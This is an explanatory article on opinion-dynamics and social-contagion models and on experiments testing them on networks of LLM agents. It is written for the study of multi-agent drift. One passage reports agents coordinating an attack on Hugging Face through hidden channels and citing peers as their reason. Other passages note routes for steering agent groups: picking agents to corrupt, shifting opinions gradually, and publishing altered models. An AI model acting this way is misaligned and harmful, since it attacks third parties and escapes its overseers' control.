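# What models of social contagion and opinion dynamics say about drift spreading among AI agents

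## What spreads between AI agents, and the models that might describe it

Social contagion is the spread of an opinion or behavior from one individual to another through contact. Opinion dynamics covers one part of this, using mathematics to describe how opinions in a group change as its members repeatedly see what the others think and adjust their own. Researchers have worked on models of these processes since the 1950s, mostly to explain why some groups agree while others split into camps, and why a strike or a fashion sometimes spreads beyond the handful of people who start it and sometimes doesn't. In the 2020s, they became able to try the models on AI agents that read each other's messages.

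### How one agent changes another

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, a very large collection of numbers that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop with instructions and sometimes tools and memory. The agent produces a message or a command, receives the result as more text, and repeats. Its context is all the text it is given at each step.

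Agents affect each other through their context. Suppose one agent reviews a program and notes in a shared file that the tests pass. When a second agent opens the file, the note enters its context alongside its instructions, and the agent may skip a check that it would otherwise have run. Its weights haven't changed, and if it were restarted without the note, it would probably run the check. A direct message, a forum post or a web page can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) names codebases and markets among the shared settings where agents are taking on more tasks, and suggests that agents could come to interact more with each other than with people.

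Drift is a change in an agent's opinions, conventions, goals or rule-following that comes from contact with other agents while its weights stay fixed. It does not include changes the agent would have made alone.

Opinion drift is the form closest to the classical models. For example, an agent that starts out neutral on gun control argues for it after reading twenty messages in favour. A convention is a choice that matters mainly because others make the same one, such as the name for an object or the format of a log entry. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, cite earlier work in which populations of LLM agents developed shared conventions spontaneously. Rule-breaking spreads when an agent sees others get around a restriction and does the same. Self-spreading goals are aims or instructions that include passing them on, so an agent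 that adopts one also starts writing it into other agents' contexts.

One real incident looks like rule-breaking spreading among AI agents. Will Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, recounts how a group of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through channels that nobody had meant them to have. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals. In its written reasoning, one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. But Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the hidden message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Researchers who study contagion among humans face the same difficulty, because people seek out others like themselves, so a resemblance between friends does not prove that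 one influenced the other. Simulations are much less realistic, but they let the researcher decide who sees what and therefore tell influence from prior inclination.

### Who can see whom

A network consists of nodes, which here are the agents, and edges, which are the links between them. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) draw an edge from one agent to another when the first can see the second's messages. These edges have a direction because an agent can read another's messages without being read in return. An agent's degree is the number of contacts it has, and an agent with a very high degree is a hub.

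In an example network of six agents, A to F, every edge runs both ways. A, B and C all read each other, D, E and F all read each other, and C and D also read each other, which makes seven edges. C and D have degree three and the other four have degree two. An agent's clustering is the fraction of pairs of its contacts that share an edge. A has only one pair of contacts, B and C, and they share an edge, so A's clustering is 1. C has three pairs (A and B, A and D, B and D), and only A and B share an edge, so C's clustering is one third. The clustering coefficient, which is the average over all six agents, is about 0.78.

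The same agents could instead form a ring, A to B to C and so on back to A, with one extra edge between A and D. There are still seven edges, and again two agents have degree three and four have degree two. But no agent has two contacts that read each other, so the clustering coefficient is 0. The number of contacts each agent has is therefore not enough to tell how clustered a network is. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) compares thirty-agent networks with coefficients of 0.60 and 0.20, a smaller contrast than in this toy example. Instead of a network, many other experiments use a well-mixed population, in which every agent can interact with every other.

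### Four families of models

The oldest family of models treats opinion change as averaging. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, an agent's next opinion is an average of its own current opinion and those of its contacts, weighted by how much it trusts each one. Hegselmann and Krause (2002) note in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* that consensus is typical if the weights stay constant and the agents have enough confidence in each other. A later variant by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen ties each agent partly to its starting opinion, and disagreement usually lasts in that model.

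However, people do not give weight to every opinion they hear, and bounded-confidence models account for this. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each agent averages all opinions within a fixed distance of its own and ignores the rest. In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, by Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), two agents meet at random and move towards each other only if their opinions differ by less than a threshold. Lorenz (2007) reports in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* that the two groups presented their models independently. Agents converge on one opinion if the threshold is wide, but a narrow threshold leaves several clusters that no longer affect each other.

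Threshold models deal with yes-or-no decisions. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group that must join first. If 100 people have thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, the first rioter sets off the second, those two set off the third, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with the 1% threshold had a 2% threshold instead, only one person would riot, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

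*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) uses thresholds to distinguish two kinds of spreading. A simple contagion, such as a cold or a football score, needs only one source, while a complex contagion needs several different sources, and hearing from the same one repeatedly does not count. If A and B are the first adopters among the six agents, and everyone else needs two adopting contacts, only C adopts in the first network. On the ring nobody else does, because no agent has both A and B as contacts. If one adopting contact is enough, the behaviour reaches everyone in both networks, and sooner on the ring. These results illustrate the prediction that clustering helps complex contagions and slows simple ones.

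Influence maximization is the problem of choosing where in a network to start a spread so that it reaches the most people. For example, a company with ten free samples of a product would want to give them to the ten people who would lead the most people to use it. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) showed that finding the best set of people is computationally intractable in general, but that picking them one at a time, always choosing the person who adds most to the spread, comes provably close. The same calculation would identify which AI agents are most worth corrupting or guarding.

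### What the models take for granted

Some families of models represent what spreads as a number and others as a yes or no, but most of these models share a set of assumptions. Each assumption is a reasonable simplification for people but could fail for LLM agents.

- The update rule is fixed. An agent applies the same formula in round fifty as in round one, on any topic. Hegselmann and Krause do discuss a variant in which positions harden over time, but there too the modeller writes the schedule in advance. An LLM agent, as Banerjee and Moghaddas point out, can reason about a claim's content and its source before adopting it. Its weights are fixed, so in one sense it does follow a fixed rule, but the input to that rule is the whole context.

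- An agent's state fits in one number. Hegselmann and Krause say openly that they represent an opinion this way for simplicity. (Deffuant and colleagues also tried lists of yes-or-no opinions.) The state of an LLM agent is a text that may run to thousands of words, and two agents with the same score on gun control can have arrived there by different arguments and take the next message differently.

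- Nothing outside the group pulls on it. In pure averaging, the final opinion is a mixture of the opinions that the members started with, and Deffuant and colleagues left experience of the external world as a possible extension. An LLM has a default stance, the position it takes when no peer or assigned persona influences it. All copies of a model share that stance, so it can draw a whole population the same way whatever the starting opinions were.

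- The response depends only on what peers do. In a threshold model the number or share of adopters settles the matter. Baumann and Starnini showed Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, a social media post that one of the three accounts it followed had shared. It shared a post on the right to own a gun with probability 0.82, and each of three other political posts with probability 0.23 at most.

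- Errors are independent. In one of the two spreading processes that Kempe and colleagues analyse, each new adopter gets one chance to convince each contact, and succeeds or fails regardless of what happened before. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, and a message that misleads one is likely to mislead many. Anderson warns that some feature of a shared environment could make all the agents working there go wrong together. From outside this would look like contagion even if no agent had influenced any other.

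- A link means influence. The models put a weight on each edge, and in applications somebody has to estimate it. For agents it is tempting to take the message log as the map of influence. When Probine and colleagues fitted an averaging model with extra terms to discussions among copies of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, the neighbours' opinions received less than 4 per cent of the weight in each update, on all three topics. The messages were in the context and made very little difference.

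### Measuring an agent's opinion

To test any of this, researchers have to measure an agent's opinion as a number, and they do so in three main ways. The simplest is to use the agent's stated answer. Baumann and Starnini, for example, tell the model how many of the accounts it follows have shared a post, ask whether it shares the post too, and record YES or NO. This works with any model, but a single answer carries little information, and a forced choice hides how uncertain the model was.

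Token probabilities recover some of the information lost in a forced choice. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and before an LLM writes one, it computes a score for every token that could come next. Banerjee and Moghaddas ask the model to answer ADOPT or DECLINE and read the scores of the first token of each, *a* and *d*. The probability of adopting is then 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*))). Equal scores give 0.5, and if ADOPT scores 2 higher, the probability is 0.88. One query gives a precise value, but the researcher needs access to the scores, which commercial services often withhold. The formula also ignores every answer except these two.

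Neither method suits a free discussion, where agents write arguments rather than verdicts. Probine and colleagues score the text itself. A separate language model turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its stance, and does the same for two reference texts, one in favour and one against. The opinion score is the post's similarity to the text in favour minus its similarity to the text against, on a scale from −1 to 1. Of the three methods, this is the closest to how agents communicate in practice, but also the easiest to get wrong. Probine and colleagues caution that the pull towards a common opinion in their data may partly reflect the scoring procedure. The problem is smaller for rule-breaking, because the researcher can check what the agent did.

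Researchers can repeat a measurement on LLM agents in a way that no study of people allows. People remember earlier questions, get bored, and may start to wonder what the questioner is after. An LLM agent without a stored memory begins each query from the same context, and its answers differ only because the model draws its words at random from the probabilities it has computed. Baumann and Starnini put each question to Mistral 7B 200 times for every combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared, covering 147 different numbers of contacts between 1 and 155. With 200 answers, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most about 3.5 percentage points. The result is an adoption curve, the probability that an agent adopts something as a function of how many of its peers already have. For people, social scientists mostly have to infer such curves from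 observational data, in which influence and prior inclination are hard to separate.

The curve was measured for one prompt. Baumann and Starnini gave their agents no memory of earlier rounds and told them to maximize engagement. An agent that remembers refusing the same post yesterday, or one with different instructions, may have a different curve, which would need to be measured separately.

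## Thirty agents debating public policy, and the test of opinion averaging

Averaging is the easiest of the classical models to test, because it predicts a group's final opinions from its members' starting opinions and who listens to whom. Probine and colleagues tested it in June 2026 on groups of thirty LLM agents that argued about climate change, vaccines or gun control. The agents drifted towards a common opinion, but mostly not the one that averaging predicts.

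### What averaging predicts

DeGroot's model takes one line:

z(t+1) = W z(t)

The list z(t) holds every agent's opinion at step t. Row i, column j of the table W holds the weight that agent i gives to agent j's opinion. No weight is negative and each row adds up to 1, so every new opinion is a weighted average of current ones.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are in a line. A and C each give half their weight to themselves and half to B. B gives half to itself and a quarter to each of the others. On a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), A starts at −0.6, B at 0.6 and C at −0.2. After one step they are at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, after two steps at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and they eventually converge to 0.1. The plain average of their starting opinions is −0.07, but they converge to a higher value because B has twice the influence of A or C, since both of them listen to it.

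The consensus theorem generalizes this example. Suppose that influence can travel from any agent to any other, directly or through intermediaries, and that at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. Then all opinions converge to the same value, as Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) set out in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*:

π₁z₁(0) + π₂z₂(0) + … + πₙzₙ(0)

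The influence weights π are positive, add up to 1 and satisfy πW = π. In the example they are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) describes DeGroot's contribution as bringing standard results about Markov processes into a social setting. In a Markov process, something moves at random between places with fixed probabilities. If a token moves from agent i to agent j with probability equal to the weight i gives to j, then πᵢ is the long-run share of time it spends with agent i.

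How quickly disagreement shrinks depends on the eigenvalues of W, which are the factors by which W multiplies particular patterns of opinions. The largest is 1 and corresponds to full agreement, which averaging doesn't change. If λ₂ is the second largest in absolute value, disagreement halves about every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) steps. In the example, λ₂ is 0.5, so the gap between A and C halves at every step.

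Friedkin and Johnsen's version adds a pull back to the opinion each agent started with:

z(t+1) = λ_avg W z(t) + λ₀ z(0)

The two weights λ_avg and λ₀ add up to 1. If A, B and C give their starting opinions half the weight at every step, they settle at about −0.28, 0.35 and −0.02, so they never reach agreement.

Both equations contain nothing except the agents' own opinions, past and present. Probine and colleagues add a term for the default stance:

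z(t+1) = λ_avg W z(t) + λ₀ z(0) + λ_b b

Here b is a single opinion that pulls on every agent with weight λ_b, and the three weights add up to 1. The experiment was designed to test which of these terms are necessary to model LLM agents.

### Eight equations for the same debates

The agents ran on three small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4b. Each agent's prompt gave it one of five positions, from complete opposition to strong belief. On its turn, an agent read up to ten posts drawn at random from those of the agents it could see. It then wrote a short justification for its own use, followed by a post. The networks were randomly generated, some with hubs, some with separate communities and some with no particular structure.

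For each pairing of model and topic, Probine and colleagues ran 32 debates of about ten time steps. They fitted eight equations to 24 of the debates and tested the predictions on the other eight. Four of the equations leave out the default stance: averaging alone, averaging with an anchor to the starting opinion, and both of these with extra weight for like-minded peers. Two more add the default stance to the anchored versions. In the last two, each agent moves from its current opinion towards the default without hearing the others, and one of these two also includes the anchor.

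To give like-minded peers extra weight, the model multiplies each peer's weight by e^(−γ|zᵢ − zⱼ|) and rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1. If γ is 0, differences in opinion don't affect the weights. At 0.71, the value fitted for Qwen3 on gun control, a peer whose opinion is one unit away counts about half as much as one with the same opinion.

The table shows the cumulative error in the group's mean opinion on the test debates about gun control.

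| Terms in the equation | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 2.87 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| Averaging, starting opinion | 2.87 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| Averaging, like-minded peers | 2.69 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| Averaging, starting opinion, like-minded peers | 2.69 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| Averaging, starting opinion, default | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Averaging, starting opinion, like-minded peers, default | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.05 |
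| Starting opinion, default (no peers) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| Default (no peers) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.08 |

The default stance accounts for almost all of the improvement in accuracy. It helped most for Llama 3.1 on vaccines, where it cut the error by 88 per cent. For Qwen3, it cut the error by 56 to 66 per cent, depending on the topic. It helped least for Gemma 3 on climate change, where plain averaging was already fairly accurate. There, the error in the mean fell only from 0.57 to 0.49, and the error over the whole distribution of opinions rose slightly.

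Anchoring to the starting opinion added almost nothing, with a fitted weight of at most 0.04 for every model and topic. This is surprising because the prompt reminded agents of their assigned position every time they posted, which should have made them more stubborn. Probine and colleagues note that the reminders may have affected the fitted weights and that other prompts could give different results.

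Adding a preference for like-minded peers to the equation changed the error by at most 2 per cent, sometimes for the worse, once the equation included a default stance. Without the default, the preference lowered the error by up to 15 per cent (for Llama 3.1 on climate change), presumably because it was compensating for the missing default. But the agents could not choose whose posts to read, and among people much of the preference for similar others works through that choice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents that pick their own contacts. The hard cut-off in bounded-confidence models is a separate hypothesis.

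The last two rows of the table are the strongest evidence against opinion averaging. For Qwen3 agents on gun control, an equation without peer influence did as well as any other. Peers did have some influence elsewhere. The fitted weight on neighbours was 0.17 for Qwen3 on vaccines and 0.16 for Gemma 3 on gun control. Still, in most of these debates, the average opinion could have been predicted quite well from the default stance alone.

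Probine and colleagues tested whether averaging would do better if some links carried more influence than others, fitting a separate weight for every link on two fixed networks. On test debates, the error in the mean fell from 0.21 to 0.19 for Gemma 3 on vaccines but rose from 0.25 to 0.31 for Llama 3.1 on climate change, so the separate weights were of little use. The default stance was just as important with sixty Llama 3.1 agents as with thirty.

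### What is left after ten steps

The fitted weights limit how long a starting opinion can last. For Qwen3 on gun control, an agent's next opinion is 0.68 times its current one, plus 0.05 times the average of its neighbours, plus 0.27 times the default of 0.64, with no separate weight on its starting opinion.

Each agent's new distance from the default is at most 0.68 times its old distance plus 0.05 times the average distance of its neighbours. No neighbour is further away than the most distant agent in the group, so at every step the largest distance falls to at most 0.68 + 0.05 = 0.73 of its previous value. After ten steps it is at most 0.73¹⁰, or about 4 per cent, of its original value. An agent that starts completely opposed, at −1, is 1.64 away from the default and ends up within about 0.07 of it.

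This argument does not depend on the shape of the network. Hubs and communities can change how opinions shift along the way, but a group of thirty opponents and a group of thirty supporters still end up with the same opinions within ten steps, about the length of the debates. If someone planted extreme opinions in such a group at the start and then left, the effect would be gone by the end.

An anchor could preserve part of the starting opinion. The largest anchor weight in the nine fits was 0.04, for Llama 3.1 on gun control, compared with 0.29 for the default. With those weights, at most about 12 per cent of the original distance from the default would remain in the long run. A committed agent would also change the outcome, because it keeps influencing the others at every step.

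The 4 per cent applies to the course the equation predicts, and individual agents scatter around it. Adding the default stance greatly improved the prediction of the group's average opinion but not of how widely opinions were spread. The scoring method also has weaknesses. Probine and colleagues rated 100 of the Llama 3.1 posts on climate change themselves and found that the automatic score was accurate for strong agreement but noisier for scepticism. An agent's first score also comes from its prompt and its later scores from its posts, so a difference in tone between prompt and posts could look like movement towards a default.

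### Confidence above every starting value

Averaging also rules out certain outcomes altogether. An average always lies between the smallest and the largest of the numbers that go into it. If all agents start between 0.4 and 0.6, none of them can be outside that range after one step of averaging, and therefore none can be outside it after any number of steps. The same is true with an anchor, since the starting opinions are inside the range too. This is the convex-hull bound. (The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents. For single numbers it is just the interval from the lowest to the highest.)

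Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, looked for violations of this bound in medical diagnosis. Three agents received the same list of symptoms, and each named its five most likely diseases out of 42, with a probability for each. They then revised their answers for five rounds. The agents formed a ring, and each saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, including a short explanation. Ten cases, three models and three repetitions gave 90 runs.

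In one case the correct answer was COVID. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B began with nearly identical opinions, and over the five rounds its probability rose from 0.60 to 0.93. No form of averaging can produce that. Pokharel and Dantu therefore gave each agent a hidden anchor, an opinion of its own that keeps pulling on it and need not match anything it has said:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) − α (xᵢ(k) − xⱼ(k)) − βᵢ (xᵢ(k) − bᵢ)

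Here xᵢ is agent i's list of probabilities, j is the neighbour it can see, and bᵢ is its anchor. α sets how strongly the agent is pulled towards the neighbour, and βᵢ how strongly it is pulled towards the anchor. This is DeGroot's model if βᵢ is 0, and Friedkin and Johnsen's if the anchor is the agent's starting opinion. The default stance in the policy debates was one opinion for the whole group, whereas each agent here has its own anchor for each case.

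Nobody can observe the anchor bᵢ directly, so the fitting procedure estimates it. The procedure finds the values of α, βᵢ and the product βᵢbᵢ that best predict the changes from round to round, then divides the product by βᵢ. With so many adjustable numbers, a good fit is weak evidence for the equation, so Pokharel and Dantu also fitted it to two repetitions of a case and predicted the third. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 if every prediction is perfect, 0 if the predictions are no better than always predicting the average change, and negative if they are worse.

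| Model | Anchor, same runs | Averaging, held-out run | Anchor, held-out run | Runs that leave the range by more than 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | 0.13 | −0.94 | 27% |

The hidden anchor seems to work for all three models on the runs used for fitting, but on new runs it works only for Llama. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, predictions on new runs are much worse with the anchor than without it. The strength of the pull was about the same in all three models, but Llama's anchors lay far outside the range of starting opinions, while the other two models' anchors lay close to it. An anchor close to the starting opinion gives almost the same predictions as the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and nothing then pushes opinions out of the starting range.

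The last column depends on how large an overshoot counts as leaving the range. If 0.02 is enough, all three models leave it in about three quarters of runs. But the agents generate new probabilities each round with some randomness, which could by itself produce small overshoots. The evidence is weak even for Llama, because in 46 per cent of cases the data from a single run could not rule out that an agent had no anchor.

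Confidence might also rise above every starting value without a hidden anchor, if agents combine different pieces of evidence. Suppose two doctors consider two diseases equally likely. Each does a different test, and each test alone would justify 60 per cent confidence in the first disease. Together the results justify 69 per cent. Averaging cannot represent this because it finds a compromise between opinions instead of adding up the evidence behind them. However, the three Llama agents had all read the same list of symptoms, so they had little separate evidence to combine. The large swings did not make Llama more accurate either. Its final diagnosis was right in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent for each of the other two models.

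### Debates without a default stance

The evidence so far comes from topics on which a model has probably learned something in training. Averaging describes discussions of invented topics better. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents spend twenty rounds discussing what kind of person a fictional Noah is. Of the five models tested, Mistral Large fit DeGroot's equation worst, with a sum of squared errors of 1.10, while DeepSeek V3 followed it almost perfectly, with 0.009. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the Friedkin-Johnsen model describes small teams well.

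The agreement in the Noah discussions is less impressive than it looks. The prompt told agents to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. He and colleagues also judged the fit on the same discussion they had fitted. For five agents, DeGroot's model has twenty adjustable weights, while a twenty-round discussion gives it only 95 new opinions to explain. Once the agents agree, any set of weights correctly predicts that their opinions will stay the same. The result does support the view that averaging can be a fair description when the agents have no default stance on the topic.

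In January 2026, Yazici and colleagues reported a test of the consensus theorem that used real topics and longer discussions. Groups of twenty agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, discussed subjects such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for eighty rounds. The prompts told each agent how much weight to give itself and its neighbours, so W was known in advance. In 315 discussions the agents usually came close to agreement, as the theorem predicts. But when Yazici and colleagues used the theorem to predict whether the final opinion would be for, neutral or against, they were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The agents leaned against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when a large majority had started on the other side.

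Yet the time that disagreement took to halve closely matched the theorem's formula with λ₂. A weak default stance would explain why the model gets this speed right but the final opinion wrong, because the network would still largely determine how quickly agents agree while the default slowly moved the whole group. Suppose λ₂ is 0.8 and the default has a weight of only 3 per cent per round. Disagreement then halves in 2.7 rounds instead of 3.1, a difference that would be hard to notice. But after eighty rounds, the group's original average has lost 91 per cent of its weight in the group's opinion.

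A pull of this kind can arise without an opinion about the topic. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model and updated it by formula. The model only turned the number into a sentence, which a second copy turned back into a number. Twenty agents discussed whether an invented town should expand its railway. The agents believed nearly everything they heard, and their starting beliefs averaged 0.50, so averaging predicts a consensus near 0.50. The consensus was near 0.50 with GPT-5.4, but 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama-4-Scout.

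This happens because readers don't recover exactly the opinion the writer held. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, a mild preference for roads, at 0.35, was read as a stronger one, at 0.24, while preferences for rail were read roughly accurately. The distortion in a single message is small, but it is always in the same direction and accumulates over twenty rounds. GPT-5.4 also exaggerated preferences, but equally on both sides, so the errors cancelled. When Akbar and colleagues made some agents stubborn, the distortion no longer built up, and opinions settled close to what the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts for all four language models tested.

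The default stance that Probine and colleagues fitted to the policy debates could be a view the model learned in training, a bias in how it reads and writes, or a mixture. The difference doesn't affect predictions of where a group ends up, but it matters a great deal for preventing the drift, because a bias in reading and writing would also affect topics on which the model has no view.

### Moving the end point

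To test whether training is responsible, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, first measured what moves opinions in conversations between two agents and then changed the training. The agents discussed twelve statements, on topics ranging from the flatness of the earth to whether pizza is better than sushi, and their agreement was measured on a scale from −2 to 2. After each round of a discussion, the researchers asked both agents for their opinions, then removed the question from the agents' memory so that it would not affect the rest of the discussion.

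They split every change of opinion into four parts. The first is the pull of the other agent, in proportion to the distance between their opinions. The second is the pull of the default stance. The third is a tendency to agree with whatever statement the agent is given, which they could detect by also asking about the opposite statement. An agent with this tendency agrees both that climate change is important and that it is not. The fourth is the pull of the opinion that opened the conversation.

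Across six models, the default stance, which was usually close to the model's answer when prompted alone, explained the most. The other agent's influence came second for most models, but it was at least as strong as the default for GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable. More capable models may be more open to influence, but these two also changed their opinions least overall, so peers may account for a larger share only because the default had less effect. Brockers and colleagues add that the models differ in many ways besides capability. The tendency to agree was about as strong as the other two effects in Llama 3.1 and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok.

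For the training experiment, the researchers collected Telegram messages about climate change and had GPT-4o-mini sort them by stance. They then fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral, an open-weight model, each on 725 messages from one of the five levels of agreement. The opinion the agents moved towards rose steadily with the level of agreement in their training messages. Agents trained on strong disagreement moved to the disagreeing side, which prompting alone did not achieve in any of the models compared.

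This is the best evidence that where a discussion ends up depends partly on the model's weights, because when the weights were changed, the end point changed with them. The evidence is limited, since the test covered one model and one topic, and each version also received a prompt with the matching opinion. Fine-tuning can determine in advance where drift will lead, though it is not itself drift. Someone who publishes a slightly altered model could steer the discussions of every group that uses it without sending any messages.

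### Why a crowd of copies is not wise

People often let several agents discuss a question in the hope that the group will be more accurate than any member. In 2010 the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson worked out when averaging justifies that hope, assuming that each agent starts with the true value plus an error of its own. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) summarizes their result as saying that a large network reaches a precise estimate if and only if no agent has too prominent a position. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) gives the formal condition that the largest influence weight must shrink to zero as the network grows.

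The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, with weights π₁, π₂, …, πₙ. If the errors in the starting opinions are independent and each has variance σ², the error of the final opinion has variance σ²(π₁² + π₂² + … + πₙ²). With equal weights this is σ²/n, which goes to zero as the group grows. But if one agent keeps a weight of 0.3 no matter how many others join, the variance cannot fall below 0.09σ².

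Copies of one model can meet the condition on influence and still fail, because their errors are not independent. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The variance of an equal average then contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by n². This simplifies to

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

More agents reduce only the second part. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance for 100 agents is 0.505σ², slightly worse than the 0.5σ² for two agents with independent errors. Giving every agent in the network equal influence does not help, and neither does a better way of averaging.

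The real correlation can be much higher than 0.5. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave fifteen open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters 529 rough-estimate questions, of the kind that asks how many piano tuners work in a city. They measured errors in powers of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. By the formula above, thirty copies are then equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. In practice, for the median model, the error of a team of thirty was 1.7 per cent lower than that of a single agent. The copies' answers to any one question varied independently around a wrong value.

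After the agents had twice read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93 per cent, but the error its members shared had hardly changed. An observer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become much more confident for no good reason.

Mixing different models helps only modestly. In the same study, errors of different models correlated at 0.59, which makes thirty agents equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Teams of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than teams of copies of one model, but no mixture was more accurate than the best model alone. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama, which judged how bets on real events had turned out. Their errors correlated at between 0.53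 and 0.69, and combining them raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 9 if their errors had been independent. The models often failed on the same questions, typically because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

Adding independent evidence helps more than adding agents that read the same evidence. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had an LLM agent read synthetic documents and report what they implied about an unknown quantity. Errors in repeated readings of the same document had a correlation of 0.72. Bara then used a statistical method that treated every report as independent to estimate a range for the quantity. With one report, the range contained the true value 94 per cent of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, it was much too narrow and contained the true value only 26 per cent of the time. Bara also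 kept the number of reports fixed and increased the number of independent sources behind them. With sixteen sources, the same method did as well as those that corrected for shared sources.

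## Agents with distant opinions, and the test of bounded confidence

Bounded-confidence models, in which agents ignore opinions that differ from their own by more than a cut-off, predict that a group can stay divided permanently even if all its members hear each other. If drift followed this pattern, an unwanted opinion could survive in one part of a population without the rest adopting it. In experiments so far, LLM agents have rarely behaved this way unless something in the set-up made them.

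### Two rules with a cut-off

In Hegselmann and Krause's rule, every agent updates at the same time:

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

The threshold ε is the largest difference an agent tolerates, and the average includes the agent's own opinion. Suppose four agents hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and ε is 0.3. The first two hear only each other and move to 0.1, while the other two move to 0.9. The gap between the pairs is now 0.8, so their opinions stop changing. Plain averaging with equal weights would have put all four at 0.5 after one step. Bounded confidence with a threshold of 0.65 would also have put them at 0.5, but after three steps.

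In the rule of Deffuant and colleagues, two agents that meet and differ by less than ε both move:

xᵢ → xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ) and xⱼ → xⱼ + μ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

μ sets how far the agents move, and at its maximum of 0.5 the two agents meet halfway. The four agents again end up at 0.1 and 0.9, because meetings across the gap have no effect. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) describes a variant for online social networks in which agents can also replace their contacts. A smaller threshold produces more echo chambers in that variant too.

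If the pair at 0.9 were agents that had started to tolerate cheating, the other pair could not change their minds, but the tolerant pair could not spread their view either. This protection is fragile. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule, a fifth agent at 0.5 is just close enough to influence the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 and be influenced by them, and after six steps all five agree on 0.5. An attacker could also start near a group's opinion and move away slowly. A pair of agents with a threshold of 0.3 would follow a leader that shifts its opinion by up to 0.1 per step to a position they would have ignored at the start.

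### The first experiment

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing the equations in such simulations with LLM agents, to their knowledge for the first time. Their main model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Ten agents received personas with starting opinions spread evenly from −2 to 2. At each of 100 steps, one random agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reacted, so each agent had about ten chances to change its opinion. A separate language model scored the reactions. All fifteen topics were questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy.

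The standard deviation of opinions, a measure of their spread, fell from 1.49 to 0.60 when the agents discussed false statements and to 0.66 when they discussed true ones. The average moved towards the truth, to −1.33 for false statements and 0.52 for true ones. Agents that never interacted moved in a similar direction when the researchers repeatedly asked for their opinions. Much of the change therefore came from the model's default stance.

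In one run, all ten agents started out fully convinced that global warming is a hoax. Bounded confidence is a form of averaging, so it predicts that they would stay convinced, but they ended at −1.3.

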